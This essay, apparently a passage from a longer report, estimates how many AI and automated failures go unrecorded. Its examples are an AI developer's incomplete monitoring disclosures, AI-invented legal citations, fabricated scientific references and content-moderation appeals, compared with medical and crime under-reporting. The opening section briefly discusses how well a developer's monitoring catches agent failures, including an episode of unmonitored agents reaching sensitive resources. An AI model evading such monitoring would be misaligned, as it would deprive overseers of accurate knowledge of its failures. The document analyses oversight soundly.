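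The reviewers had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This affects any estimate of how many failures the company missed. If monitoring has found ten failures, readers who believe it catches 80% of all failures will estimate a total of about 12, while readers who believe it catches only 40% will estimate 25.

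This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report, and one case can't show that withheld evidence is usually worse than published evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits the company with disclosing alarming episodes that it could have kept private, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These disclosures are reassuring only if Anthropic hasn't left out the worst episodes.

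Developers have reasons for withholding details. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic left some weaknesses out of the public text to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where an attacker or a future model could learn from them. A website that an agent has broken into may need time to fix the flaw before anyone names the site. Competition is another reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

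These are good arguments for withholding a transcript or the details of an attack, but weaker ones for withholding a count. An attacker would gain very little from knowing how many incidents were found, how many were described and how many runs were searched. Competitors could infer something about the scale of a company's research from the number of runs, but rounding it would reduce that risk, and Anthropic has already published its figure of 481 million. METR's assessment offers a partial model for handling the information that is withheld. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose whether redactions had affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

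## How much AI failure reaches the courts?

Court records include failures that companies would have preferred to keep quiet, because developers can choose what they disclose but not who sues them. The records still omit most other failures, because a lawsuit takes many steps and most injured people don't complete them. Fake citations in legal briefs are a partial exception, since the briefs containing them are in the court's files. But nobody seems to have audited a random sample of filings, whereas researchers have checked more than 100 million references in scientific papers.

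### From harm to judgment

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, an influential account from the early 1980s by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, divides the start of the path to court into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they realise that something has harmed them, blame when they hold a person or company responsible, and claim when they ask for a remedy. If the other side refuses, they may file a lawsuit, which a court decides or the parties settle. The order isn't rigid. In *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, Hammerslev reviews 572 articles that use or cite this framework and emphasises how institutions and other people shape what the injured person does next.

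Suppose a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for reclaiming a deposit. A tenant who never learns the right deadline won't know they were harmed. One who does may blame the landlord, or feel foolish for trusting the chatbot despite its warning about mistakes. If a letting agent passed on the chatbot's answer, the tenant will probably blame the agent and may never know that AI was involved.

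Small losses usually end at the claiming stage, when the company gives a refund or the customer gives up. A rare exception came in 2024, when British Columbia's online tribunal for small claims ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal is cheap to use, whereas in an ordinary court a lawyer would have cost more than the passenger could win.

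Many companies' terms of service also require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, usually without a public record. The same terms often forbid class actions, so a failure that cost a million people $20 each may produce no case.

Settlements remove more of the evidence. If the parties settle before anyone files a lawsuit, the public record contains nothing about the dispute. If they settle afterwards, the complaint stays public, but no court decides whether it was true, and a confidentiality clause usually stops the parties from discussing the case. The wrongful-death suits over chatbots could end this way. A list of complaints therefore includes unproven allegations, but counting only judgments would leave out every case that settled.

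Miller and Sarat measured some of these losses around 1980 by surveying American households about problems that mostly involved at least $1,000. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim and 50 to a court filing. Of every 1,000 discrimination grievances, 294 led to a claim and 8 to a court filing. These figures are old, and they count only grievances, so they leave out people who never noticed an injury. If one in ten applicants wrongly rejected by hiring software suspected discrimination, and 8 in 1,000 of those went to court, about 1 in 1,250 wrongful rejections would lead to a lawsuit.

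### Invented citations

Language models sometimes make up court decisions, including names, dates and quotations, and people cite them in court filings. This failure is unusually easy to prove, because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and the other side has a good reason to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after they cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented.

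The main public list is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin, a French legal researcher, includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list covers false quotations and made-up arguments as well as fake cases, whether or not the court punished anyone. Charlotin says it does not cover all fake citations.

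The database had 1,455 entries in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The entries seem fairly accurate. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, read the orders behind 117 American entries listed under lawyers or their staff and removed three, two because the litigants had represented themselves and one because it was a duplicate.

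Whether a fake case is detected depends on who reads the brief. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often find fake cases and judges sometimes do. Neither group catches them reliably. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for the hearing, and one judge asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised the problem.

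A judge must then write about the fake citation, and the decision must reach a searchable database. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports a March 2025 search of Westlaw, a commercial legal database, that found eight opinions from federal trial courts and only one from a state trial court. State trial courts handle the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely appear on Westlaw.

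Some decisions also leave out details needed to count AI failures. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) found 111 Canadian decisions that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases, but 54 of the decisions did not identify the fake citations. If all 211 came from the other 57 decisions, those decisions averaged 3.7 each. If the remaining 54 had the same average, the total would nearly double. In 29 of the 111 decisions, the court did not establish whether AI was responsible.

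The mix of people on these lists is also hard to interpret. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers in October. These counts don't show that people without lawyers make the mistake more often, because nobody has counted how many AI-assisted briefs each group files. People without lawyers may also be more likely to get caught if most of their opponents have lawyers.

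### Is the problem shrinking?

Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The recent figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions. The list grew by 729 entries between mid-May and 10 October, when Vaquill counted 2,184. Judging by the quarterly figures, courts issued only about 600 of those decisions in that period, so the rest must have been older. If he finds another 86 decisions from the third quarter, its total will match the first quarter's present count. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about a problem that has become routine.

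Liu, Stammbach and Henderson were more pessimistic in *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026). They identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and described the number as growing steadily. However, their chart shows a running total, which can't fall. They also gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were fake with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The GPT-5.1 result is a good reason to doubt that newer models always invent fewer citations, but it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

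These test rates are far higher than any rate seen in court. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing at least one fake. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts filings in American cases at roughly 200 million. Dividing that by the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's October list gives one documented case per 134,000 filings. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that the count includes only fakes that somebody caught and that the denominator includes filings written without AI. Many filings also cite no cases. The true rate for AI-assisted briefs could be anywhere between these two rates.

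### What an audit of filings would take

A random sample of briefs would settle the matter, but there appears to be no published audit of one. The number of filings needed depends on the rate *p* and on the acceptable margin of error *e*, expressed as a share of that rate:

filings needed ≈ 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *e*²)

The 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, this works out as follows:

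| Aim | Filings needed | Filings with fake citations expected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 3,000 | 3 |
| Estimate within 50% of the true rate | 15,400 | 15 |
| Estimate within 20% | 96,000 | 96 |
| Estimate within 10% | 384,000 | 384 |

The first row uses a different formula, based on the chance of finding none. The sample should contain only filings that cite cases, and preferably only one filing per lawsuit, since a person who files one fake citation often files more. If the true rate were as low as the documented 1 in 134,000, even the 50% margin would require about two million filings.

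Software could screen the citations first, but a person would need to check the results because it wrongly flags too many genuine citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested checkers on genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. If the 15,400 filings contain ten citations each and 2% of those are real but missing from the database, GPT-5 would flag about 770 genuine citations, while only about 15 filings would contain fakes. Someone with a Westlaw subscription could check the flagged citations in a few weeks, so the audit looks feasible. It should also include briefs written before ChatGPT, because people make citation errors too. The software found more than ten such errors in the older briefs that the researchers had used to build their test.

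### Scientific papers, where the whole record is open

Chatbots also invent scientific references. Researchers can look for these without waiting for anyone to complain, because reference lists are public and can be checked against large catalogues of real papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), probably the broadest audit, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from three archives where researchers post their own manuscripts (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

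The team searched for each title in two catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to things other than academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references still failed to match, as they had before ChatGPT existed, so the team counted only the increase above that earlier level. For example, if 0.5% of references had been unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.9% were unmatched now, the estimated share of invented references would be 0.4%.

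By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, as were 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues project 146,932 invented references across the four archives in 2025. The method can't show which references are fake, and it would count failed matches with any other new cause as hallucinations. But the rate was higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports hallucination as the explanation.

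A second audit, which Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found a much lower rate in PubMed Central. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At the end of 2025, there were about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Papers had roughly 39 verified references each, so about 0.013% of references were fabricated, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues had estimated for August.

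The gap probably comes largely from which references each team checked. According to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers*, Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference would enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number or a made-up one. The excluded 23% may therefore contain most of the fakes. About 91% of the references the checking system flagged were fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that the team did not measure what share of the fakes it found. The *Lancet* figure is better read as a minimum, and the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is a better guide to the rate.

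Careful checking by hand matters in small studies too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and could verify only 30 as invented, so counting them all would have overstated the problem about fifteenfold.

The usual safeguards record little of what the audits found. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv manuscripts with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references had survived peer review and editing. Corrections are even rarer. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. A count based on corrections would have found about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers.

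Neither audit measures how often chatbots invent references, because most of the references it counted came from people. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of model-generated references were fake. The share in published papers is far smaller because many authors either find references without a chatbot or check the ones it gives them.

### What malpractice claims taught medicine

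The Harvard Medical Practice Study compared lawsuits with a direct count of medical failures. Its team randomly sampled about 30,000 patient records from 1984 at 51 New York hospitals. Nurses and records analysts screened the records for warning signs, such as an unexpected return to the operating theatre. Doctors then reviewed the flagged records and judged whether treatment had injured the patient and, if so, whether negligence was to blame. They found injuries in 3.7% of hospital stays and negligent injuries in about 1%.

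Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, then matched the same patients to the state's records of malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed claims. The rate was 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the state (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%). The other 39 of the 47 claims in the sample (83%) came from patients in whose records the doctors had found no negligent injury.

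The researchers estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across the state, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. Comparing these totals would suggest a recording probability of 13%, nearly nine times the true figure, because most of the claims were about something other than these injuries.

Some negligent injuries never lead to a claim because patients often can't tell a medical mistake from the course of their illness, and because American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and turn down small cases. Patients also bring claims where there was no negligence, partly because they see a bad outcome but not its cause, and may have to sue to get evidence of what the cause was. Whether a claim is paid is also a poor guide to whether there was negligence. When the Harvard researchers followed up the claims years later, 10 of the 24 with no treatment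 injury had ended in payment, compared with 5 of the 9 with a negligent injury. A secret settlement over an AI product would therefore be weak evidence of a failure, even if its terms leaked.

The 83% may be too high, because reviewers often disagreed about negligence and a hospital record can omit the mistake. Studdert and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims using insurers' files as well as hospital records, and the doctors found no error in 37%. That is still a large share, and the insurers' files don't cover injured patients who never made a claim.

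No comparable study exists for AI, and one would need a much larger sample. If a chatbot failed seriously in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and 1.5% of those failures led to a claim, researchers would have to review more than half a million conversations to expect eight matches, the number the Harvard team found. They would also need to know who the users were, which only the company could tell them.

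## What do content-moderation appeals say about automated errors?

Many more people complain about a deleted post than file a lawsuit, because complaining is free and takes a few minutes. Social media platforms use AI to find and remove posts that seem to break their rules. In the European Union, they must let users challenge these decisions and publish how often the challenges succeed. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the complaints they ruled on. That rate can't be applied to all removals, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, re-checks samples of its removals and finds that about one in ten is wrong.

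### From removal to reversal

A classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) might score each new post for how likely it is to contain nudity. If the score is high enough, the platform removes the post automatically or passes it to a human moderator. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) then requires the platform to send the user a "statement of reasons". The user can complain to the platform, which has to reconsider and can't leave the second decision to software alone. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

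A wrongful removal appears in the record of reversals only if the user notices it, appeals and wins. Most harmful content that a classifier misses never appears there, because when a post stays up, there is no decision to appeal unless somebody reported the post and the platform refused to act.

Platforms publish a measure of missed content called recall, the share of rule-breaking content that their automated systems catch. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 52%, Instagram 73%, and YouTube 0.15% for users' content. YouTube's figure is so low that it may reflect an unusual method of calculation. YouTube also reported an accuracy of 98.9%. Accuracy, the share of all the classifier's decisions that are right, is a poor measure when violations are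 rare, because if one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a classifier that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate.

### Between 2% and 97%

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal against 5% of the removals, and 40% of the appeals succeed. That makes 50,000 appeals and 20,000 reversals. The share of removals that were wrong is

error rate = (share appealed × share of appeals that succeed) + (share not appealed × error rate among those) = 0.02 + 0.95*u*

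where *u* is the unknown error rate among the 950,000 removals that nobody appealed. If all of those were correct, the overall error rate is 2%. If all of them were mistakes, it is 97%. It equals the 40% success rate of appeals only if *u* is also 40%, meaning that unappealed removals are wrong just as often as appealed ones.

More appeals would barely narrow the range. If users appealed 10% of removals with the same success rate, the error rate could still be anywhere from 4% to 94%. A small random check would narrow it much more. If moderators re-examined a random sample of 1,000 unappealed removals and found 6% wrong, the estimated overall error rate would be 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 7.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.3% to 9.1%.

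### What the European reports contain

Platforms have had to use a common template for their DSA reports since July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out what to enter in each field. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Own-initiative measures | Restrictions imposed without an order from an authority or a formal notice that the content is illegal |
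| Measures solely taken by automated means | Restrictions that software alone processed |
| Complaints submitted | Complaints to the platform about a restriction or about its response to a notice |
| Decisions upheld | Complaints after which the platform's original decision stood |
| Decisions reversed or partially reversed | Complaints after which the platform changed its decision, wholly or in part |
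| Decisions omitted | Complaints that led to no decision, for example because the user withdrew |
| Precision | The share of automatic removals that were correct |

"Upheld" means the user lost. The template doesn't separate complaints about automated decisions from those about human decisions, so the reports don't include a reversal rate for automated removals alone.

The statements of reasons go into the European Commission's public archive, the DSA Transparency Database. Its *Research API* documentation lists fields including "automated_detection", for whether software found the content, and "automated_decision", for how far software decided what to do about it. If a classifier flags a post and a moderator removes it, the detection is automated but the decision isn't. The database's front page shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in six months, 43% of them for fully automated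 decisions.

The labels aren't consistent across platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X reported making nearly all of its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible. The totals can also disagree. YouTube reported 29.95 million own-initiative actions on users' content, but the database has only 0.17 million. Outsiders can't match a statement to a particular post or user, so they can't re-check a removal or find out whether the platform later reversed it.

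### Three companies compared

The next table combines Trujillo and colleagues' figures on actions and precision with the complaint figures in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the same official reports. All figures are for the EU in the second half of 2025.

| | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube, including ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative actions | 258.7 million | 227.7 million | 78.2 million |
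| Complaints | 15.4 million | 15.3 million | 7.0 million |
| Share of complaints reversed | 46% | 36% | 10% |
| Reversals as a share of actions | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Possible error rate from appeals alone | 3% to 97% | 2% to 96% | 1% to 92% |
| Error rate implied by reported precision | 2.4% | 4% and 3% | 13.7% (ads 3.7%) |

The ranges are approximate because some complaints are about posts that a platform declined to remove. They are still almost as wide as in the invented example.

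The share of complaints reversed is nearly five times as high at TikTok as at YouTube, which suggests that TikTok makes more errors. But YouTube's reported precision implies that its automated removals of users' content are wrong almost six times as often as TikTok's. Neither measure ranks the platforms reliably, because the regulation calls for a description of how each platform calculates precision but doesn't prescribe a method, and the share of complaints reversed depends heavily on how many hopeless complaints a platform receives. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, more than 90% of the total for all very large platforms.

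TikTok's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its reversals amount to 2.8% of its actions, which is more than the 2.4% error rate implied by its precision, even without counting mistakes that nobody appealed. Both figures could be right if human moderators made many of the mistakes, or if TikTok restored some posts that its software had correctly removed.

The overall reversal rate of 39% also leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes. Depending on those outcomes, the rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%. The European Commission gives a lower figure of 30% for the 165 million decisions that users have contested since the DSA took effect. Even if reversals have risen, the cause could as easily be a change in who complains as a change in the classifiers.

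### Re-checking removals at random

Meta's rechecks come closest to the random sample the calculation needs. Reviewers recheck samples of content that Meta has acted on and label each item as breaking the rules or not. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The samples include removals by both software and human moderators.

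Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first results, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. There were still more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in those three months, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. By the end of June 2026, precision (the share of removals that were correct) was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

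These results suggest that Meta's unappealed removals are wrong much less often than its appealed ones. Meta's reversals in the EU equalled 2.4% of its actions there. If 10% of those actions were wrong, as in the worldwide samples, then about 8% of the unappealed ones were wrong, compared with 36% of the appealed ones, and appeals corrected roughly a quarter of the mistakes. The precision that Meta reported for its automated systems in the EU implies that only about 1.5% of unappealed removals were wrong. Both estimates are uncertain, because the first applies a worldwide error rate to Europe and the second applies a rate for software to actions that include human decisions, but both are far below 36%.

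Meta also does its own checking, so if its reviewers misapply a rule in the same way as its classifiers, the samples won't reveal the errors. Overall precision can be high even when one classifier performs badly. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 10 million violent posts with 60% precision, overall precision would be about 94%, even though four in ten removals for violence were mistakes. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each policy area when it estimates the number of wrongful removals.

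### Who complains

People seem to appeal more when they have more to lose. At Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body in Dublin, 44% of eligible disputes came from people who wanted their account back and 16% from people who wanted a particular post restored. Account suspensions became its largest category soon after it began accepting them, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). Shopping sites reverse many of the decisions people complain about (93.5% at SHEIN and 90.3% at Google Shopping), possibly in part because sellers may lose income when their listings disappear.

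Users also have to know that they can appeal. The centre received eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months, although Pinterest reported 184 million own-initiative actions in the EU in the second half of 2025. The centre says that none of the platforms does enough to tell people about dispute bodies, which may help explain the low number, though Pinterest's users may also be more contented. The platforms' own complaint systems may also discourage people from appealing. The Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

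The type of account probably matters too, but the public data can't show how much. The Transparency Database has a field for account type but the complaints template doesn't, so nobody outside the platforms can compare the appeal rates of businesses and private users. The dispute body's cases hint at a difference. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 disputes in which the centre reviewed a post that a platform had left up. The groups won 68% of their disputes, compared with about 58% for everyone else. An organisation that collects evidence of hate speech will pick its cases more carefully than an individual user.

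None of these comparisons isolates the effect of stakes, knowledge or account type. Disputes, like bug reports, can also surge for reasons unrelated to the software. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, after it started covering Instagram and account suspensions and several organisations began sending cases in bulk.

### Reversals that aren't machine errors

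A platform can reverse a decision that was correct when the software made it. The rule may have changed since. In 2025 Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to avoid enforcing "policies that no longer exist". A user who gets an account back for that reason may well have broken the old rule. A platform may also reverse a decision because the user supplies context that the classifier never had, such as a licence to sell a restricted product.

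Other cases are matters of judgement. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with the nipples blurred. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the photo but showing it only to adults, and Meta did so in March. The removal was therefore only partly a mistake, since the photo did need some restriction. The centre doesn't say in its account whether software or a moderator removed it.

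Reversals that result from new rules or new information make even the lower bound less reliable. If they made up a quarter of the 20,000 reversals in the example, the minimum error rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%. But reviewers also sometimes reject appeals that should succeed, and counting those errors would raise the minimum.

Some clear machine errors may never be appealed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a "very brief period". If a company finds a bug like this and restores the posts itself, users may have no reason to appeal.

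### Disputes decided without seeing the post

Appeals Centre Europe usually doesn't get to see the disputed content, though an outside reviewer should otherwise be a better judge of a platform's mistakes than the platform. It asks the platform for the post and, if nothing arrives within 30 days, may decide for the user by default. Of its 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 (72%) were defaults. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of those (59%).

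The platforms' error rate in these disputes would be 88% if every default were counted as an error, and 17% if the platforms had been right in every defaulted case. A default is weak evidence of whether the platform was right. The centre says that platforms sometimes claim they can't locate the content, and a YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

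Defaults probably also explain much of the platforms' high loss rate in their own DSA reports. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025, and suggests that stronger cases reach this stage or that platforms are too lenient when they review themselves. Both may be true, but 85.5% is close to the centre's rate of 88% with defaults included and far from its rate of 59% without them.

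Defaults have also become more common. Judging by the figures RTÉ quotes from the centre's first report, which covers November 2024 to August 2025, they made up about half of its decisions in that period. Most of the later defaults concern suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those.

The centre reviewed nearly 600 cases about removed posts and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them. It overturned 63% of decisions to leave posts up, and 70% where the complaint was about hate speech. We can't tell from these disputes how much harmful content stays up, because people chose which posts to contest. Meta estimates that from random samples too. In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of what people viewed on Facebook, up from 0.15%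 to 0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the increase to world events rather than to its moderation.

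## How do other fields find out what their records miss?

Judging from appeals alone, the error rate of content moderation could be almost anywhere between 2% and 97%, and only a random sample of removals could narrow the range. Medicine, criminology, road safety and seismology have dealt with the same problem for decades. Researchers in these fields calibrate a routine record by comparing it with a better measurement of the same thing to see how much the record misses. The share missed varies so much by type of harm, place and year that a correction calculated for one record is usually wrong for another.

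Aviation has a large record that nobody has calibrated in this way. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential accounts of safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA warns users that voluntary reports aren't a random sample and can't show how common a problem is. Several thousand reports of planes straying from their assigned altitude could be most of the cases in a year or a small fraction of them. The reports are also likely to be biased, because pilots have more reason to report a broken rule than a confusing chart. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA recommends the database mainly for its narratives, which explain how problems arise.

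### Side effects that nobody reports

When a medicine harms a patient, the doctor, the pharmacist or the patient can report it to a national monitoring system. To find out how many reactions go unreported, researchers follow a defined group of patients and look for every reaction, a method called intensive monitoring. In England, for instance, they have identified everyone who received a new drug and sent questionnaires to the doctors who prescribed it.

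Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed a comparison between the reactions researchers found and those that reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. An analyst who trusted that figure would multiply the number of reports by about 17 (1 divided by 0.06). But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which gives multipliers from about 6 to 50. When nearly all reactions go unreported, a difference of a few percentage points greatly changes the corrected total.

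Doctors don't reliably report serious drug reactions more often than other reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was still 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites two studies of dangerous skin reactions with very different results. Canada's national system received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin come away. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had their reactions reported. The two groups aren't identical, and a centre that studies these reactions probably reports more of them than most hospitals do.

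How readily people report drug reactions also changes over time. According to Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), Ghana received 13 reports per million people in 2012 and 126 in 2018. Medicines are very unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous in six years. In the United States, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold from 1998 to 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. That implies about 85% more reports per prescription, but the reports alone can't show how much of the increase came from riskier medicines rather than readier reporting.

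Publicity can make reports rise much faster. In 2007, New Zealand patients began receiving a new version of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, with different inactive ingredients. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous three decades. It received more than a thousand in the next year and a half as the press covered patients' complaints, although tests found nothing wrong with the active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie describe the episode in *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009). Multiplying those reports by 17 would have falsely suggested an epidemic.

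A multiplier also can't reveal a reaction that nobody has connected with the drug. Seventeen times zero reports is still zero.

### Reading the charts

Hospitals ask their staff to report cases in which care harms a patient. In *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared these reports with two other methods, using the records of 795 randomly chosen patients at three large American hospitals. One was a set of official indicators, which software calculates from the codes that hospitals assign at discharge. The other was a structured chart review, in which trained reviewers searched each patient's record for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and investigated any they found. A doctor then checked whether care had caused harm.

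amednews (2011) lists the number of harms found by each method:

| Severity of harm | Chart review | Discharge codes | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, prolonged the hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Hospital staff reported about one harm for every 90 found in patients' charts, and none of the deaths or near-deaths. The researchers deliberately chose hospitals with well-established safety programmes, so neglect is unlikely to explain the gap.

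Classen and colleagues add the three columns to get 393 harms, which assumes that no two methods found the same one. That is doubtful for the deaths, because only about nine of the 795 patients died. The chart review and the discharge codes each found four deaths that care contributed to, and if these were all different, care would have contributed to eight of the nine. The two methods more likely found the same four. If so, the codes missed none of these deaths but missed more than nine-tenths of the harms that prolonged a stay.

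The researchers also tested the chart review. At one hospital, a team led by doctors examined everything on file about the same patients, including their earlier health histories. Measured against this fuller review, the chart review identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, the discharge codes 5.8%, and the staff reports none. A broader set of codes identified 46.6% but wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients. Even the fuller review misses harm that nobody wrote down, so Classen and colleagues describe all their counts as probable minimums.

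Reviewers using this method seem to agree reasonably well. *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time* (Sharek, Parry and Goldmann, 2011) found satisfactory reliability between a hospital's own reviewers and outside ones. But their agreement doesn't settle which definition of harm to use. Classen and colleagues found harm in 33.2% of admissions, whereas the Harvard study that compared injuries with malpractice claims had found it in 3.7%. The Harvard team counted only injuries that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Leaving out the mildest category in the table would remove 58% of the harms the chart review found, so the definition accounts for part of the gap. Sicker patients and a more thorough search may account for the rest.

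### Asking the victims

Police records contain only the crimes that somebody reports and an officer writes down. To count the others, the US government also asks a random sample of households about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. This survey covers about 240,000 people in a normal year. Tapp and Coen (2025) report in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that, according to victims, the police knew about 75% of car thefts, 48% of violent crimes, 41% of burglaries and 25% of other thefts. Car theft is probably among the most reported crimes because insurers usually want a police report before they pay for a stolen car.

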